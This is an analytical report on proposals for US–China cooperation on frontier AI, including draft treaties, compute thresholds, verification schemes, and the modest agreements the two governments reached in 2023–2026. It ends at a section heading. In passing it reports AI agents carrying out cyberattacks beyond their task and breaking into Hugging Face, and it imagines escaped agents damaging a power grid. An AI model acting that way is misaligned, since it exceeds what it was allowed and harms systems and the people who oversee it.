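# Why ambitious US–China AI cooperation proposals keep recurring

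## What are the ambitious proposals, and who makes them?

Since 2023, people outside government have proposed many arrangements for the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), to manage the technology's dangers together. Some would only establish regular talks, while others would require both countries to stop training more powerful systems and let inspectors into their data centres to check. The two governments have so far agreed to talks, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a statement on nuclear weapons, none of which limits how powerful a system either country may build.

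The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the system performs well. American and Chinese companies do most of this work, so a slowdown that left out either country would not last long.

Proposers mainly fear that people will lose control of an AI system or use one to make weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the fear about control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. A model's behaviour emerges from training, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the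 weights well enough to say why a model made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. A superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, might then disempower humanity on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Even without a superintelligence, someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments act against far smaller risks in other fields.

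Americans wrote most of the plans in this section, largely for American readers. Most of the plans did not come out of official talks between the two governments (Track I), unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from both countries (Track II), or unofficial meetings that serving officials also attend (Track 1.5).

### Where "ambitious" begins

The proposals differ most in how much each government would give up. Exchanging information about risks would require giving up little. An incident channel, which one government could use to warn the other about an AI system that has escaped control or attacked something, would require only slightly more. Shared testing standards go further, since the two countries would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, but each could still build whatever it liked. Under training limits with inspection, a government would forgo systems it could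 have built and let inspectors from its rival or an international body into some of its most valuable industrial sites. A treaty would make those limits law and penalize violations.

In this report, a proposal is ambitious if it would bind both states to limit, pause or pool their frontier AI development, or open it to inspection, and modest if it would do less. Testing standards are modest while each government decides for itself what to do about a bad result, but become ambitious if a failed test obliges a country to stop a training run.

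### The proposals since 2023

Such proposals predate the present wave. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) wrote up a 2018 meeting on coordination among great powers, with co-authors from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Partnership on AI and several other bodies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted a pause by international agreement. Publications in 2025 included *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a technical study of inspection; *The AI Deal of the Century*, a RealClearWire op-ed urging President Trump to negotiate a deal against superintelligence; and MIRI's draft.

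Proposals came faster in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released *AI 2040*, whose recommendation is called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, has since changed his mind about who should move first, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Amodei (2026), the head of a leading laboratory, made his own proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a more cautious scheme, and the blog Continuations argued for a slowdown with checks borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation.

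| Date | Proposal | Type of body | What each state would have to do | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | AI safety organisation | Impose a moratorium if laboratories do not pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, public and verifiable |
| October 2024 | PauseAI | Campaign group | Join a global pause on training | A long pause needs other countries to join; the US should start now |
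| June 2025 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Research report | Let international inspectors count chips and set up cameras in data centres | Physical access, or location devices on the chips |
| July 2025 | RealClearWire | Op-ed | Agree to prevent superintelligence | Trump has to overrule the hawks |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | AI safety organisation | Ban large training runs, put chips under monitoring, restrict research | Global enforcement; the US and China can each verify independently |
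| July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Forecasting nonprofit | Declare computing power, pause new training, then open research to view | Mutual audits; a way to destroy new computing power if the deal fails |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | Author of Plan A | Regulate at home | The US goes first and invites China to match it |
| 2026 | IFP | Think tank | Draft joint guidelines and prepare verification | Slow down only if automated AI research crosses set thresholds |
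| September 2026 | Amodei | Laboratory head | Coordinate on the pace of progress | China must not overtake; chip restrictions stay |
| Undated | Continuations | Blog | Slow down and accept checks on very large data centres | Verification modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

IFP's entry falls below the line and is there for comparison. Amodei's sits near it, for reasons that come up later.

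Some parts of the proposals hardly change from year to year. Nearly every plan depends on reciprocity. PauseAI argued in 2024 that no country would hold back its training for long while others carried on. Scher and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after around six months of an American pause. Since 2025 the detailed plans have also relied on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a friendly response to Plan A, describes the plan's core as an arms control deal and "an old and simple idea".

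Other parts of the proposals have changed considerably. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, MIRI's draft allows for one lasting decades, and Plan A proposes a managed slowdown that ends around 2040. MIRI's draft would also outlaw some of the research that Plan A would publish.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, a number outsiders can estimate. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted.

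The ban would immediately outlaw training runs as large as some that companies have already done, though people could keep using existing models. According to the draft, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its R1 model and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ on gpt-oss-120B, both above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computing.

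To enforce a limit on operations, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which an inspector can demand at a suspected site. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Owners would then have to gather their chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside these facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for training, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

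By rough arithmetic, the cap protects the threshold for the ban fairly well but the threshold for monitoring hardly at all. An H100 running at half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level at which monitoring should start.

Inspectors in the monitored facilities would first establish whether the chips are training new models or only running old ones. They would begin with continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking, which would allow more uses with fewer visits.

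Chip controls alone would not stop progress, because researchers could find ways to train a stronger model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would police the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because an idea known to only one person is harder to detect than a stock of chips.

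An Executive Council, with the US and China as its first members, would govern the arrangement. A small council can amend the rules quickly, and the draft openly gives other countries less weight. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined. It would press those that refused with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and could disrupt a superintelligence project "if needed".

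Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they add a staged path from the present situation to the full agreement. They concede that the political will does not exist, that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that the controls carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They drafted the agreement now because leaders who become alarmed will need a text ready to negotiate.

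### Plan A

*AI 2040* arrives at a similar bargain through a year-by-year story about how the US and China avoid a race to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. He and Larsen had earlier co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast of disaster that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

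The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which the host of a Lawfare podcast explained as testing a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that American leaders in the story make only good choices, which is a very large assumption, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would. The story therefore has to explain why China would agree. The post's author, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, says Chinese leaders share some of the worry about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

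Rodriguez and Cox place the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country then publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. Companies can still run their existing models during the pause, and monitors check that the chips are used for nothing else.

The two governments meanwhile take joint control of the supply of new chips and search for existing ones. The authors estimate that sales records and the size of data centres would let them find 98.5% of existing chips, which companies then move to licensed sites that the other country can audit. For the worst case, the authors assume that a cheating government has hidden all of the remaining 1.5% and is using it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. By their calculation, that government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage,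 which is one reason the plan has an end date.

After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but keep the weights private because a covert project or a terrorist could use them. The US and China together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. Around 2040, once they are confident of a solution, they give AI systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons.

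A deal that lets both sides build more data centres needs some protection in case it collapses. One proposal is for the US to put its new data centres in Mongolia and China to put its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own machines rather than lose them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes an alternative, which is to give each side kill switches for the other's data centres.

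The authors also sketch a plan to stop AI development, called Plan S, and treat it as a serious option. They prefer Plan A because they expect any treaty to fail eventually, as the START nuclear agreements did after about thirty years, and they want the world to have made progress on alignment by then. Someone who thinks the deal would last, and that more capable AI would do little for safety in its early years, should prefer Plan S. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and stop researchers from sharing new algorithms at all. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared, but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

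Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the plan from the other direction. In its account, software progress pauses around 2030, but total computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2040 with the machines intact, the race would restart with about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030. The objection is strong, and Larsen has accepted much of its logic. He defends the build-out only if verification and the mutual threat of destruction both prove reliable.

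That reliability is hard to vouch for today. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, as well as the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is not on track. Alexander thinks the technology would take one to two years. Both could be right, but work that nobody has begun leaves little time to spare before a decision in 2028.

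Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to follow. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This seems to conflict with MIRI's estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months. Both can be right only if Chinese companies would catch up quickly and then find it much harder to advance on their own. Whether the US can safely slow down before China signs an agreement depends on how far this is true.

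### Amodei's essay

Leaders of AI laboratories came late to these ideas. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that the US and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task.

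Amodei does not want a halt, but he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Much of the essay concerns what companies should do, beginning with giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wants governments to help companies in democratic countries coordinate, because some agreements to limit the pace of progress are legally difficult without that help. He also wants the US and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports his reasoning that control over the pace cannot be limited to the West.

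At the same time, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to prevent the theft of models and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Only the last step of his essay is therefore an ambitious proposal, and there he asks only for an attempt. He also offers China less than Plan A, which gives Beijing a tie, because he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes concern in China that the American calls for restraint are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, which is understandable given the chip restrictions.

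Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, posted three words of support, but neither man endorsed the whole plan. Laboratory staff had already written their own letter in July, which IFP discusses. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns to principles for legislation and what Anthropic will do voluntarily.

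### Other proposers, and the modest majority

The most detailed ambitious plans come from AI safety organisations. MIRI and the AI Futures Project judge that superintelligence may arrive soon and could end human control, and they design their plans to prevent that. Neither limits its proposals to what is politically feasible now. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

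Philanthropic funders seldom draft treaties, but they fund people who do and the tools those treaties would need. Alexander, for example, has recommended grants to groups developing the monitoring technology that Plan A depends on. Track II participants, unlike a lone author, need people from both countries to agree on any joint text.

Many think tanks ask for much less than a treaty. They propose talks with a fixed agenda, a line for reporting incidents, or common methods of testing. IFP's proposal, a cautious one, would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would push its computing power and staff towards other work, such as spreading existing AI. IFP warns against slowing progress lightly, because the benefits at stake include new cures and faster growth. With China, it suggests using the official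 dialogue to write joint guidelines and to prepare verification in case the two governments ever want it, neither of which would require giving up training runs to start.

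## What have Washington and Beijing agreed to, and what have they refused?

The official dialogue that IFP hopes to use began only in September 2026, though the two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023. So far they have accepted only modest measures. Those measures, and how the governments described them afterwards, give some idea of how far an ambitious proposal would have to move Washington and Beijing.

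### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

At a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, the US and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that governments should work together to understand the risks. The declaration sets no limits on development and requires no inspections. Two weeks later, in California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on the dangers of advanced AI.

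Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations. The US sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. The choice of delegates probably also reflects what each government wanted from the meeting, since Beijing had a grievance about American restrictions on its technology and raising it was a job for diplomats.

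In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two governments' clearest joint statement on AI, and advocates of cooperation often treat it as a first step towards larger agreements.

MacCarthy and Schonander instead argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their account, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. The US had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which supports their account of the American side. The US did gain something in Peru, because its officials had been asking China to make a similar promise in public, but China had little to lose by agreeing. A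 limit on AI training would be different, because each government would have to give up something it wants, and would do so only if the other did too.

### The dialogue restarts

Formal talks on AI then lapsed. The next agreement to talk came two years after the Geneva meeting, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

MacCarthy and Schonander credit Anthropic with ending the gap. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. This gave China a new reason to want talks and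 the US a new reason to worry about who else might get such a model.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China policy for the administration, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement gave no details of scope, according to aisafetychina, but before the summit China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which would leave room for a broader agenda.

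Bessent's version requires very little of either government, since both would like to keep dangerous tools from criminals whatever the other does. Chinese experts were hardly more ambitious. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects where the two countries plainly share a risk, such as how to evaluate a model's safety. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to add more detailed controls to the nuclear statement, but thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unachievable.

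Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In mid-July, after that period had ended, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing whom each side should send to the first meeting. They worried about a repeat of Geneva because of rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior figures.

AI next came up on 20 September in New York, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for talks mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. It is unclear how much technical expertise either team brought.

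### Two texts for one agreement

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published what they had agreed about AI, the White House in a fact sheet late on the Friday and China's State Council in its own text on the Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

The two texts are the same in substance. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and announce an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments seem to count an earlier conversation, perhaps the one in New York, as the first.

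Washington and Beijing use different names for their AI dialogue and give slightly different dates for the next exchange. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and says the exchange will take place "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also mentions a November round.

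"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not the smarter-than-human systems that MIRI wants to ban, so the American name does not mean that the two governments have opened talks on preventing superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", and continued to write "artificial intelligence" itself. The name matters little, but the episode shows that the two governments can leave a summit with different accounts of even a small agreement, and a treaty with numerical limits could not survive such a disagreement.

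The incident channel has more practical promise, and journalists soon compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one government would have to tell the other.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told the American broadcaster VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise.

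Triolo also explained that each country would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, since a government can't share news of an incident it hasn't heard about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign some technical staff to handle reports. None of this would restrict what companies may build, but each government would have to learn more about its own laboratories and tell a rival some of what it learns, which may be uncomfortable.

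CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries.

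Exchanging test methods is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July. They wanted technical experts to share what works, without either side trading concessions. The American plan was therefore already near the modest end of think tanks' proposals, and much less ambitious than MIRI's draft or Plan A.

Six days later the US tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. Export controls had mostly covered chip shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close that gap on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

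The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold works out at roughly 750 H100s, far too few for the largest training runs. The rule can also cover chips a data centre already has, if it later starts renting them out in this way.

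Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as countries where most buyers will now need licences because of the risk that chips will end up in China. The firm also notes that people expected Congress to question the administration closely about chips reaching China.

According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the department that leads the AI dialogue with China also helped write the controls meant to keep China behind. The administration evidently sees no contradiction between the two. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has likewise argued that tighter export controls need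 not prevent cooperation on safety.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still received Trump warmly. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The dispute over chips did not stop the two presidents from talking about AI. This is some evidence for McGuire's view, but it doesn't show whether China would accept limits on training while the US restricts its chips.

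At the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, according to a paraphrase in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The article adds that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the bilateral meeting, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it describes no particular safety mechanism.

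After he got home, Trump sounded keener on guardrails, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American network NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump may have changed his mind, but one remark to reporters is weak evidence that he has.

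Bessent described something more definite that day, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would extend the nuclear statement to conventional warfare, where armies have much more use for automation. But in the same interview, Bessent first applied the agreement to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation". An air defence system that picks its own targets might violate the first version but comply with the second. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

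### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, and VOA expected it around the Shenzhen summit. It is unclear whether AI officials held one. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the round. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites the Chinese account of the meeting, which says both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The story mentions no separate session of experts, and neither NPR's report nor Reuters' interview coverage mentions one.

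If the presidents' conversation was the round of talks, it produced Bessent's military understanding and Trump's guardrails. The reports describe no shared test, no threshold for the incident channel and no list of the people who would run it. Some experts had suggested a more modest goal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was just to start discussing how each country sees the risks, and the two presidents may have done that.

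### What each government has refused

American officials have made their refusals in public. In February 2025 the US declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen in November 2026 continued this policy.

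Kratsios objected to international bodies, so a deal between two governments that used their own inspectors and created no new institution would not strictly contradict him. Trump's talk of guardrails for "the two of us" fits that distinction. But ambitious plans usually involve more than two countries. MIRI's coalition would monitor chips around the world, and Plan A would have the whole world pause new training runs. Washington would have to reverse a position it has held since early 2025 to accept either plan.

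Plan A's proposal to put US data centres in Mongolia now also conflicts with another American policy. According to KJZZ, Trump said at his press conference on 20 November that he would not let American companies build any data centres outside the US.

China's position is harder to read because its leaders speak in favour of international rules. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, and China has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control would not commit China to anything specific, and the September text does not limit China's AI development.

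Beijing's objections are more specific than its proposals. It opposes the chip controls, and Chinese scholars expect it to resist American attempts to define the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the US alone had defined. This was her own view, not the government's, but it is awkward for people proposing cooperation because Americans wrote most of the detailed plans.

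Chinese companies also publish nearly all their models for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if the US used safety talks to discourage this, China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. China would presumably suspect the same of a limit on training runs, which would harm it more directly.

Even the year's friendliest summit did little to raise expectations. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that it would not change America's choice to compete with China, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions". Bessent had used almost the same words nine days earlier.

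### Why earlier promises disappointed

The two governments have tried a pledge of restraint and a crisis line before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also set up regular meetings between ministers and a hotline for disputed cases, much like the dialogue and channel of 2026.

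At first the pledge seemed to work. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so some of the restraint had other causes. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of violating the pledge.

The pledge provided no inspections or penalties. It banned theft only for commercial advantage and allowed ordinary spying, so an accuser had to prove why a hacker had stolen something. An agreement against "dangerous" AI training would raise the same problem, because a company can use the same chips to train a harmless model or a risky one. MIRI's draft avoids this by limiting the number of computing operations used in training, but someone would have to count them, and neither government has agreed to let the other do that.

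Hotlines have failed more simply, when one side refused to talk. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call, and its defence ministry later said that the US had not created the right atmosphere for one.

American officials tend to see hotlines as most useful when relations are worst, but China has often cut off contact when the other side has offended it. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended the talks on sea and air safety established by a 1998 agreement. They did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

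An unanswered call on a crisis channel could be serious in an AI incident. If an American company's AI agents escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, the US would want to explain at once that nobody had ordered an attack, and it would need someone in Beijing to answer and believe it. But Beijing would probably be angry, and so least inclined to take the call, in the kind of emergency the channel is meant for.

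The recent record is better, with maritime talks held twice a year since they resumed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a session from 18 to 20 November, right after the new chip rule. The two militaries had also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But none of these meetings took place during a confrontation as bad as those of 2022 and 2023, so they do not show that China would now keep talking through one.

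### How close the proposals come

McGuire told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be near the most the relationship can accommodate. He reasoned that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to stop. He would like the two countries to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting talks to aim at some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

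If Bessent described the military understanding correctly, the two governments went a little further in November than they had in September. As in 2024, they did so with a declaration that neither can check. The table compares the main types of proposal with the nearest thing either government has accepted.

| Type of proposal | Closest thing either government has accepted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
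| Regular official talks | Both agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 | A settled agenda and suitable experts on both sides |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to set one up in September 2026 | A threshold for reporting, and rules that make companies report at home |
| Shared testing standards | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange test methods | A common standard, and any duty to act on a bad result |
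| Rules on military AI | The 2024 nuclear statement; in 2026, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | An agreed scope and a way to check compliance |
| Monitoring of chips | The US makes exporters check whether foreign data centres serve Chinese companies | Consent from China, and any check on American data centres |
| Inspection of data centres | Nothing | Access for a rival's or an international body's inspectors |
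| Pause or limit on training | Nothing beyond Trump's mention of "joint guardrails" | Any commitment to build less than a country otherwise would |
| Treaty or international authority | Both signed the Bletchley Declaration; China has proposed a world AI organisation | Binding limits, and American acceptance of global governance |

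## Does a shared threat of catastrophe override rivalry?

People who propose training limits and inspections know that neither government has agreed to any. Many expect this to change once both governments understand the danger, because an AI that nobody controls would threaten Americans and Chinese alike. The strongest version of this belief appears in an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, which holds that "no country has an interest in any actor, including itself," building a technology that could overpower any government and threaten humanity with extinction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, calls a conditional treaty "clearly in the interest of both their countries". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that both countries have "a vital interest"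 in averting a race.

The argument is strong because a superintelligence that disempowered humanity would also disempower whoever had won the race to build it, whereas in most contests between states one side's loss is the other's gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumption behind racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the US to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. But a system that strong could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival who shared the assumption would also have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An article in Lawfare concludes that both countries would probably be better off calling off the race and obtaining such systems at the same time, which would preserve the balance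 of power.

A common danger can produce an agreement only if the threat is real and both leaderships believe in it. Each must also think that racing causes the danger and trust the other to hold back.

Proposals for cooperation focus mostly on whether the threat is real, which researchers still disagree about. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But a government can want to avoid a catastrophe without being certain it will happen, so this disagreement is probably the smallest problem for the proposals.

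Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to race, though this link is easier to overlook. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in 2024 that superintelligence could escape control, and concluded that the US should race harder. He argued that with a big enough lead, the US could slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety work. He thought hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another forum post. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan works only if China doesn't react as it falls behind and Washington uses its lead for safety. Those are good objections, but an official can still sincerely fear losing control of AI and think the remedy is to build superintelligence first.

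### Why two worried states might race anyway

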